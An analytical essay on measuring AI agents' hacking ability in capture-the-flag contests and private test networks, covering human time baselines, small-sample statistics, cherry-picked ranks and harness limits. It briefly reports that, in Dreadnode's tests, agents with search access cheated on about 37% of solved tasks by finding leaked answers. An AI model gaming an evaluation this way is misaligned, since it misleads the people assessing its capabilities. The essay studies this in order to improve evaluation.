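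Prizes motivate some teams more than others. 0ca reports that Neurogrid offered its top three AI teams $50,000 in AI credits. A prize like that might persuade the leaders to work through the night, but it gives a team in 60th place little reason to do the same. Late starts also add noise to the rankings when speed breaks ties, as Anthropic found at AI vs. Humans. One remedy is to time each team from when it opens a task rather than from the start of the event.

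### How Palisade measured human time

Petrov and Volkov expressed AI ability in terms of how long tasks take humans. At Cyber Apocalypse, the clock for a task started when a participant first downloaded its files or launched its server, and stopped when they submitted the flag. Hack The Box rates the difficulty of its tasks in the same way, using the median participant's time.

They then applied a method from METR, which fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures:

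p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes people, p(t) is the AI's chance of solving it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the AI has a 50% chance of success.

The estimate was about one hour, meaning that agents in March 2025 solved half of the tasks that took a median participant about that long. Petrov and Volkov write in their abstract that agents could "reliably" solve such tasks, which is too strong for a 50% success rate.

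Because t and h appear in the formula only as a ratio, any proportional error in the human times causes the same proportional error in the horizon. If every recorded time is twice the real working time, the horizon doubles too, even though the agents solved the same tasks.

**Idle time.** Suppose a player opens a task at 10 p.m., works for 20 minutes, goes to bed, starts again at 8 a.m. and submits the flag at 8:40. The recorded time is 10 hours and 40 minutes for one hour of work. Using the median protects the estimate against a few players like this, but not if most players take long breaks.

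The same problem could affect claims about speed. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the agent CAI was 774 times faster than people at reverse engineering, taking nine minutes where they took 4.8 days. These figures are sums of the average completion times for all tasks in the category. If the human clocks ran overnight, the ratio partly measures people's time away from their desks. CAI's advantage was greatest on "very easy" tasks, at 799 times. This is consistent with clocks running overnight, because a night's sleep adds proportionally far more to a ten-minute task than to a ten-hour one, but CAI may also have been at its best on easy tasks.

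Recorded time overstates the work a task takes when a player does several tasks in parallel. A player who opens three one-hour tasks and switches between them might finish all three after about three hours, with nearly three hours recorded for each. Teamwork has the opposite effect, because two players who finish a task together in 30 minutes have done an hour of work between them.

A team that never submits the flag has no solving time, so it is left out of the median. Suppose ten teams open a task. Three solve it in 30, 60 and 90 minutes, and seven give up after five hours. The median recorded time is 60 minutes, so this counts as a one-hour task even though most of the teams failed. If the seven were included as "more than five hours", the median would be more than five hours. Leaving them out makes hard tasks look quicker than they are and the AI's time horizon look shorter.

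**The choice of expert.** Petrov and Volkov's text refers to a median participant, but the caption of the chart showing their estimate refers to the top 1% of human teams, or about 81 teams. They tried several cutoffs and found that the estimates kept "a similar order of magnitude", which is enough only for a rough figure. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), which compared small groups, beginners averaged three hours on one task and experts 37 minutes, so either time could correctly be given as the task's length.

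Idle time pushes the estimate up and leaving out people who didn't solve the task pushes it down. Nobody has measured by how much, so I would read "one hour" as anything from perhaps 20 minutes to a few hours. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), published the same year, used five sets of cyber tasks and put the best models' horizon at six minutes, which is below even that range. For one set, Cybench, the human time for each task was that of the first team to solve it, the fastest in the field. Peters also used those times as the main guide when estimating how long other contest tasks would take people. In a discussion of the work, Peters agreed that relying on the fastest times could be a significant reason why the result was so much lower than METR's for software engineering. The models, harnesses and tasks also differed from Palisade's, so the choice of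 human times may explain only part of the tenfold gap between the two estimates.

### Time horizons since 2025

The one-hour estimate is now out of date. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work led to the formation of a research group called Lyptus Research. The group's 2026 study drew on ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study estimated a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

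The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter threshold of 80%. In the formula above, if β is 1, the 80% horizon is only a quarter of the 50% one, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, as of February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than that trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that AISI rated at over eight hours on every attempt, despite a deliberately low limit on how much text it could process. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

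The longest task in that set takes an expert about 12 hours, which is too short to measure the best models in human time. AISI had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest, and it had few human times for the longest ones. It has since adopted harder tests, including the simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat that network in every completed run. This is more impressive than solving any one-hour puzzle, but it can't be converted into human hours.

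### When the human field uses AI

Human competitors' scores rose as the models improved. At picoCTF, the teams ranked sixth to fiftieth solved between 71% and 92% of the hard tasks each year from 2021 to 2025. In 2026, teams in those ranks solved all of the hard tasks, and the whole top 50 finished with identical scores, according to Kearns and colleagues. An agent that missed a single hard task would probably have made the top 50 in 2025 but could not have done so in 2026.

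Kearns and colleagues consider other explanations and find them weak. They say the tasks were about as hard as before. Leaked solutions usually cause a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but these solves came as soon as the contest opened. They conclude that AI is the most plausible cause, and I agree, although they could not observe which tools anyone used.

Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark is more direct evidence because it labelled some accounts as agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active. Agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams but only 33 of the top 100. They made up 2.7% of accounts and earned 4.6% of the points.

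Hack The Box says its data doesn't prove that agents are the reason those teams finished at the top. A company with a large, skilled security team is more likely to finish near the top, and also more likely to employ someone who can set up an agent. The other teams aren't a human-only comparison group, because the rules allowed every player some help from AI. A team with no agent account could still have used it all weekend. Hack The Box reserved the right to interview teams in line for prizes, but it was checking for too much automation, not for AI use in general.

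The median solve came 26 hours into the event in 2024 and less than 14 hours in by 2026. Pogorelec notes that the tasks, the competitors, their preparation and their tools also changed over that period, so nobody can say how much of the difference is due to AI.

Neurogrid would allow a cleaner comparison if one of its two fields was free of AI, as intended, but Hack The Box's report doesn't describe any check that the human-only teams followed this rule. Checking is hard online because, as LakeCTF's organizers point out, players on their own machines can always run a local model. If some "human-only" teams used AI, the AI teams' true advantage was larger than reported. For example, suppose unaided teams solved 6% of the tasks and AI users solved 20%. If one in ten "human-only" teams secretly used AI, the human-only average would rise to 7.4%, and the measured ratio between the two fields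 would be 2.7 instead of 3.3. The human-only team most worth checking is the one that finished all 36 tasks, because the claim that people still led at the top depends on it.

AI doesn't help every team, though. IT Brief reports that the weaker AI-augmented teams at Neurogrid were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

### People and agents in the same contest

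*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* describes a 24-hour contest with 17 new tasks that researchers from William & Mary and IBM held on a university campus. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. While the people played, the researchers ran four agent harnesses with three Claude models each, for a total of 12 configurations.

The best configuration, a proprietary agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 tasks and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. Claude Code with the same model would have come third. The weakest configuration solved one task, and by my count from the published results, the median solved three or four. The headline result is therefore the best of 12 combinations of harness and model, each of which had up to three attempts at every task.

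The researchers gave the participants in this study an AI assistant with access to the same three models, so the human competitors were not an unaided baseline. The logs contain 2,299 messages, and participants most often pasted in the whole task and asked the assistant to solve it. Most of the participants were undergraduates, 17 of the 41 had never played a CTF before, and only three rated as experts. So the study found that a good agent in 2025 could beat most teams of students who had a chatbot, which is a much weaker result than beating experienced hackers.

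The way time was measured also favors the agents. The paper reports that the best agent needed about a fifth as much time as the humans, but the human time included meals and sleep, while the agents' time included only the periods when they were running.

I would put less weight on the paper's comparisons between types of task. It reports the same gap between agents and people, 10.47 percentage points, for three categories. In a fourth, it reports that the agents were almost 56 points ahead, although no configuration solved more than 40% of those tasks. The overall scores don't depend on these figures.

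The researchers also asked the proprietary agent's developers to help it with the five tasks it had failed. With a few hints and some practical assistance, it solved two of them and reached 5,700 points, enough for first place. This is a useful measure of how much a little human help can add, but the developers already knew which tasks the agent had failed.

### Recruiting people instead

Testers who need to know what unaided people can do could recruit participants and watch them work. They could choose people with known experience, block AI tools, exclude breaks from the timing, and record failures as well as successes. This would solve almost every problem with Palisade's time measurements.

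Random assignment would also help with the question that Hack The Box's 2026 data leaves open, because the stronger players couldn't all choose to be on the same side. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial of the effect of AI access, with 157 participants, that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026.

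The main drawback is cost. If each attempt took eight hours and professionals charged $100 an hour, having five of them attempt each of AISI's six longest tasks would take 240 hours and cost $24,000. That is more than three times the prize pool that attracted 403 teams to AI vs. Humans. The tester would get only five completion times per task, and fewer if some people failed.

Supervised work is also less like real hacking in some ways. A paid participant alone in a quiet room has no teammates or rivals, may not have their favorite tools, and may give up sooner than someone defending a place on the scoreboard. Open contests provide that motivation, although their puzzles also simplify the job. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) moves the comparison from contests to the authorized break-ins that companies pay for.

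Recruited baselines can also go out of date quickly if the participants use AI. In RAND's research, people struggled with the harder CTF tasks even with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no security expertise can now solve all of those tasks with agents. Unaided human ability changes much more slowly, so scores from before 2023 might still be a good guide to it. But the solutions to the tasks used then are now online, so those tasks are poor tests of an AI.

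The best affordable option is probably for an organizer to pay 20 people of known and varied experience to attempt a live event's tasks in a supervised room while everyone else plays online. If the people in the room take an hour on tasks that take the online field four, the organizer can use the difference to correct roughly for idle time. If the online field is suddenly much faster than the experts in the room, it is probably no longer a human baseline.

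## What a score or a rank can support

Even if an organizer could show that the tasks were new, that nobody helped the agent and that the human teams worked unaided, the contest would still produce only a score and a rank. People use these to support claims of very different strength:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The system solved this task once | It had no access to the solution, it got the answer by solving the task, and no person did part of the work |
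| It solves such tasks at a certain rate | The same for every solve that counts, plus enough tasks, a fair choice of tasks, and a full record of the attempts |
| It outperforms a certain share of people | All of the above, plus a known group of people who worked unaided and were trying |

A single genuine solve can be important evidence of what agents can do. If an agent breaks into a well-defended server by itself, that one case shows it is possible, even without a larger sample or a human baseline. But it doesn't show how often the agent would succeed again, and most headlines about contests concern rates and ranks.

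### Nineteen out of 20

Four agents each solved 19 of the 20 tasks at AI vs. Humans, a success rate of 95%. Even if the tasks were a random sample from a huge pool of similar ones, an agent's success rate across the whole pool could be well below 95%, because it may have been lucky with these 20.

The usual textbook formula puts the rate between 85% and 105%, which is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, explain that the formula works only for samples large enough that their averages follow a bell curve. In their simulations, its intervals were too narrow for small tests, and even with 100 questions a "95%" interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which has these limits:

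(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The Wilson interval contains all the true solve rates that would make the observed score unsurprising, so it can't go below 0% or above 100%.

If a system solves 19 of 20 problems, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such problems is about 76% to 99%. For five of six, the score of both Google and OpenAI at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, the interval is about 44% to 97%. Those six problems alone therefore can't rule out a success rate below half.

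Small samples also make it hard to rank agents. At AI vs. Humans, Palisade's React&Plan agent solved 14 of the 20 tasks. The four leading agents each solved those 14 and the same five others, and no AI team solved the last task. If React&Plan and one of the leaders were equally good, each of those five tasks would be equally likely to favor either agent, and all five would favor the same one about one time in 16. The leader was probably better, but a five-task difference is weaker evidence of that than a gap of more than 30 places on the scoreboard suggests.

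### Tasks are not a random sample

The interval of 76% to 99% accounts only for chance in the selection of tasks, but these tasks were not a random sample. Petrov and Volkov chose offline tasks from two categories and tuned the difficulty to an older agent. The interval therefore describes how the agents might do on other tasks the same organizers would have chosen in the same way.

A week later, CAI solved 20 of 62 tasks at Cyber Apocalypse, which gives an interval of 22% to 45%. This doesn't overlap with the earlier interval. Both calculations are correct, but the contests drew on different kinds of tasks. CAI's operators stopped it after three hours at both.

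Tuning the difficulty of tasks on the model being tested can almost decide its score in advance. If an organizer removes every task the model can solve, it will do badly on the rest, however capable it is. If the organizer tunes the tasks so that the model solves half, a score of 50% mostly shows that the tuning worked. Organizers can reduce this problem by tuning the tasks on one system, testing others, and publishing the first system's score for reference.

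The number of flags can also make a sample look larger than it is. The 62 tasks at Cyber Apocalypse contained 77 flags, because some tasks had several. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI captured 30 of the 77 flags, or 39%, while Petrov and Volkov report 20 of the 62 tasks, or 32%. Both figures are correct, but an agent that can't get through the first stage of a task may also miss all the later flags in that task, so results on the 77 flags are not independent. Bowyer and colleagues found that the textbook formula also fails for small tests with related questions, even after the standard adjustment.

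### The lopsided olympiad

The mix of easy and hard tasks can matter more than the number of tasks. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues this about the 2025 gold-medal scores and sets aside the dispute over how they were verified. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which range from 5 for that year's easiest problem to 50 for the one Chen calls "brutal".

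An olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. In 2025, the five problems that the AI systems solved had difficulty ratings of 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. A system that could solve problems rated up to 25 would have scored five out of six, the same as one that could solve problems rated up to 45.

AI had already passed the lower of those levels. Google's AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad, and in May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved one rated 30 from a US competition. The exam could not show whether the new systems matched AlphaProof's best result, because it had no problems rated between 25 and 50.

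Epoch AI does credit the systems with greater reliability, because each produced five complete proofs with only one submission allowed per problem. That is a real achievement, although a system can write many proofs internally before choosing one to submit. The argument also relies on one coach's ratings, which Epoch AI acknowledges are subjective, but the gap between 25 and 50 is wide enough that modest errors in the ratings wouldn't change the conclusion. To find the limit of a system's ability, organizers need tasks spread across the range where they expect that limit to be.

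### One run or several

An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation with 60,000 agent runs on 500 software-repair tasks, testing every combination of model, harness and settings ten times. The best and worst scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The scores still varied when the models were set to always pick the most likely next word.

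One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. A tester could honestly report any of these figures, so a result needs to include the number of attempts and how the tester combined them into a score.

A score from a contest with 20 tasks is much noisier than one from a test with 500. In several of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the standard deviation between runs was about 1.5 percentage points. If the tasks in a contest were about as unpredictable, and independent of one another, the standard deviation for 20 tasks would be five times as large, at about 7.5 percentage points, or 1.5 tasks. At AI vs. Humans, the highest-ranked agent with 19 solves came 20th and the agent with 18 came 34th, so ordinary luck could have made a difference of 14 places.

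Repeating a 20-task contest many times would give a precise average for those tasks, but the tester would need more tasks to get a sample that better represents hacking.

### Top 5% of whom?

A rank becomes a percentile only after someone chooses the field. At AI vs. Humans, CAI was in the top 5% of registered teams but the top 13% of those that solved something. At Cyber Apocalypse, where 8,129 teams registered and 3,994 solved at least one task, the choice matters even more for the weaker agents:

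| Agent at Cyber Apocalypse | Tasks solved, of 62 | Rank | Among registered teams | Among teams with a solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 | 859 | Top 11% | Top 22% |
| Palisade Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 | Top 31% | Top 62% |
| Palisade Aider | 3 | 2,953 | Top 36% | Top 74% |
| Palisade React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 | Top 39% | Top 80% |

React&Plan solved two of 62 tasks and still "outperformed 61% of teams". Most of those teams had solved nothing, and many may never have started. Among teams that solved at least one task, React&Plan ranked in the bottom fifth.

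Petrov and Volkov describe CAI's result as "top-10%", but the strict cutoff was 812th place and CAI finished below it. The rounding is harmless. Organizers would help readers more by always reporting the number of tasks solved and both percentiles, since a percentile alone can make a team that solved only two tasks seem expert.

### Peak ranks and final ranks

A rank also depends on when someone reads the scoreboard. CAI's record in 2025 shows how large the difference can be. The figures below come from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who built CAI and whose company sells subscriptions to the model behind it:

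| Contest | Field | Peak rank | Final rank | Solved | Hours active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 163 teams | 6th, at 3 hours | 21st | 19 of 20 flags | 3 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 teams | 22nd, at 3 hours | 859th | 30 of 77 flags | 3 |
| Dragos | Over 1,200 teams | 1st, at 7–8 hours | 6th | 32 of 34 | 24 |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 teams | 14th, at 24 hours | 21st | 58 tasks | 24 |
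| Neurogrid | 155 AI teams | 1st, at 6 hours | 1st | 41 of 45 flags | 48 |

The paper's conclusion lists "Rank 1 at Dragos OT and Neurogrid". CAI won Neurogrid, against other AI teams, but finished sixth at Dragos. The paper also gives CAI an average percentile of 99, which seems to come from the peak ranks. The final ranks in the same table give an average percentile of about 94, which is still very good.

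Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the drops to planned pauses, when they stopped the agent while other teams kept playing. This explanation is reasonable for Cyber Apocalypse, where CAI stopped three hours into a roughly five-day contest and 837 teams then overtook it. CAI would probably have finished higher if it had continued, but nobody knows how much higher. Agents tend to solve the easy tasks first, so their early pace is a poor guide to their later pace. At Pointer Overflow, CAI solved 44 tasks in its first eight and a half hours and only 14 in the rest of its 24 active hours.

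The pauses explain less of CAI's results at the other events. At AI vs. Humans, CAI had one task left when it stopped, and no AI team solved that task. At Dragos, CAI scored its last points after 20.3 hours and was already stuck when its operators stopped it at 24 hours.

A rank after three hours can be a useful result if everyone started together and the entrant chose the three-hour mark beforehand. If entrants pick their best moment afterwards, every team that led at any point can report a first place.

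### Choosing what to report

The choice of comparison can exaggerate a result in the same way. The paper's abstract says that CAI reached 10,000 points at Dragos 37% faster than elite human teams. That figure compares CAI's points per hour with the average of five teams, one of which took more than 20 hours to reach that score. Without that team, CAI's advantage falls to about 18%. CAI took almost five and a half hours, and the fastest human team took only ten minutes longer.

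The paper also reports "20x velocity advantages over human teams" at Neurogrid, because CAI reached 10,517 points in 64 minutes and the others took over 24 hours. But in the paper's results section, the slower team is 0ca's, another AI entrant in the same AI-only field, so the comparison can't show that CAI was faster than people.

Selective reporting can also mean leaving out whole contests. An agent with a 5% chance of finishing in the top 5% of any one contest has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20. Readers therefore need a list of every contest the agent entered, including those where it did badly.

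Anthropic published a list of results for Claude's seven contests in early 2025. Claude placed 297th out of 10,460 teams at PicoCTF, where it solved 32 of 41 tasks, but it solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier. At Airbnb's contest, it was fourth after an hour and finished 39th of about 180 teams. If Anthropic had published only the PicoCTF result and the first-hour rank at Airbnb, both figures would have been true, but Claude would have looked much stronger than it does in the full list.

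### Correcting for solves that may not count

If some solves came from leaked answers or human help, the score needs a correction. Suppose an agent has S correct answers on N tasks, a share c of them are illegitimate, and the agent would have solved a share r of those properly anyway. Its corrected success rate is:

S × (1 − c(1 − r)) / N

If an agent got 19 of 20 tasks correct without cheating, its solve rate is 95%. If it cheated on 10% of those 19 and couldn't have solved any of them honestly, the share of tasks it could solve honestly falls to about 86%. In Dreadnode's tests on old tasks, agents with a search tool and no rule against cheating cheated on about 37% of the tasks they got correct. If that applied here, the agent's honest rate would be 60%, or about 12 tasks, if it couldn't have solved any of the suspect tasks honestly, and about 77% if it could have solved half of them.

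If c could be anything from zero to 37%, a score of 19 supports any rate from 60% to 95% on these tasks. The small sample widens that range to between 39% and 99%, since the Wilson interval for 12 of 20 starts at 39%. A range that wide is of little use. Nothing suggests that c was anywhere near 37% at AI vs. Humans, where the tasks were new, but an unverified score depends heavily on an assumption about c that most announcements leave out.

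Checking only a few traces can miss illegitimate solves. If seven of the 19 solves were illegitimate and an organizer carefully read the traces of five picked at random, the chance of missing all seven would be about 7%. With so few solves, it is better to check them all.

### Scores that are too low

A poor harness causes the opposite error, making a model look less capable than it is. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five of 62 tasks at Cyber Apocalypse, or 8%, but its harness couldn't interact with external machines, so it had a realistic chance at only about 21 of them. Counting only those tasks, its score would be about 24%. Although 8% is a fair score for Palisade's entry, it is therefore a poor estimate of what the model could do.

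Sometimes a model fails because of a trivial obstacle. In one of its defense contests, Claude could never log on to a particular server because the server played an aquarium animation made of text characters whenever anyone connected. The animation, which a person would have ignored, filled Claude's context window. The harness then summarized the session for a fresh copy of Claude, and the login attempt was lost in the handover. The failure was real, but a small change to the harness might have fixed it.

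A small budget can also lower a score. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks and found that performance rose as the models used more computing power, with no sign of leveling off. If an entrant stops an agent after three hours or $100, the score may understate what the agent can do.

Hidden help raises a score and a poor harness lowers it, but nobody knows the size of either effect, so we can't assume they cancel out. If every solve is genuine, the score is a minimum for what the model can do. If some solves are doubtful, the score can't be treated as a minimum, and without good elicitation it can't be treated as a maximum either.

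### When everyone gets full marks

If an agent completes all 20 of 20 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate is 84% to 100%. The textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the agent can never fail. A perfect score also doesn't show how much harder the tasks could have been before the agent failed, and entrants with perfect scores can be ranked only by speed.

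According to Pogorelec, the number of teams that completed every task in Hack The Box's annual benchmark contest rose from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026, although the set of tasks also changed. Fixed tests are also becoming too easy. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater of the security company Armadin says the company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He thinks such tests measure only the most basic skills.

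Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that task-by-task hacking contests are obsolete and should be kept only as routine checks on AI systems. Results from 2025 didn't justify this. Their own system, CAI, solved less than a third of the tasks at Cyber Apocalypse in the time it ran, and Claude scored zero at two hard contests that spring. The events of 2026 have made the argument much stronger for easy and medium contests. Organizers can still get useful results by adding harder tasks, but people have to write and test those tasks, and agents may be able to solve them within months.

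### Attack-and-defence contests

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues want to replace these contests with attack-and-defence ones. One advantage is that the opponents can improve along with the agents, so there is no fixed maximum level of skill. A leaked flag is also less useful when the opponent can repair the flaw.

Results from attack/defense matches can be hard to interpret. In *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between two copies of CAI on a Hack The Box platform. Each copy had 15 minutes to attack the other's machine and defend an identical one. Twelve matches were draws, and only three of the 11 wins came from capturing flags. In four of the draws, neither side found a weakness, fixed one or broke in, but both got full marks for keeping their services running, as two agents that did nothing would have.

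The comparison between attack and defense also depended on the definition of success:

| What counts as success | Share of 46 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attack: gaining initial access | 28.3% |
| Defense: fixing at least one weakness | 54.3% |
| Defense: fixing one and keeping all services running | 23.9% |
| Defense: the same, with no intrusion | 15.2% |

The agents were clearly better at defending under the loosest definition, but the study found no significant difference under either stricter one. The result under the strictest definition also depends on the opponent, since a defender may avoid an intrusion only because the attacker is incompetent.

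People had to redirect the agents during these matches, so the matches aren't evidence of full autonomy. Nobody can repeat them under the same conditions, because Hack The Box closed the platform in June 2025. Attack-and-defence contests would be a good addition to the existing format, especially for testing whether an agent can fix a system without breaking it, but they shouldn't replace that format for comparing scores between events, because each score depends on who else was playing.

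### Private test networks

Testers can also build a private network and control everything themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months on one called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

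This is stronger evidence than a contest result because AISI ran the models itself, so it didn't have to trust an entrant's account of who did the work. It also repeated the test, so luck can't explain the result. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and AISI says the models found attack paths it had not intended.

The Wilson interval for 12 out of 12 runs is 76% to 100%, with almost the same lower limit as for 19 out of 20 tasks. But the 12 runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into one network, while the 20 tasks show that an agent can solve a variety of small puzzles once each. Because all 12 runs used the same network, they provide a sample of only one for estimating how often the model would break into company networks in general.

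The network is also unusual. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the institute's caveats. No human defenders were watching, one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons, and the network had no cloud services, which most organizations now use. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, so their success doesn't show that they could have got past those machines. But the institute also says that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

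Models can also reach the maximum score on a private network. The institute's chief executive wrote that it had expected this one to last much longer. Both of the newer models succeeded in every run they finished, so their success rates can't show which is better, but time and cost can. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A contest where everyone gets full marks could also publish time and cost.

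Some private tests still include tasks that leading AI models haven't solved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, but it left most of the medium and hard tasks unsolved and solved none in the top category. A public contest could do something similar by putting a flag on a fully updated server that the organizers don't know how to break into. The organizers would need to agree beforehand on who will report the flaw to the software's maker if an agent gets in, and how long to wait before publishing the writeup.
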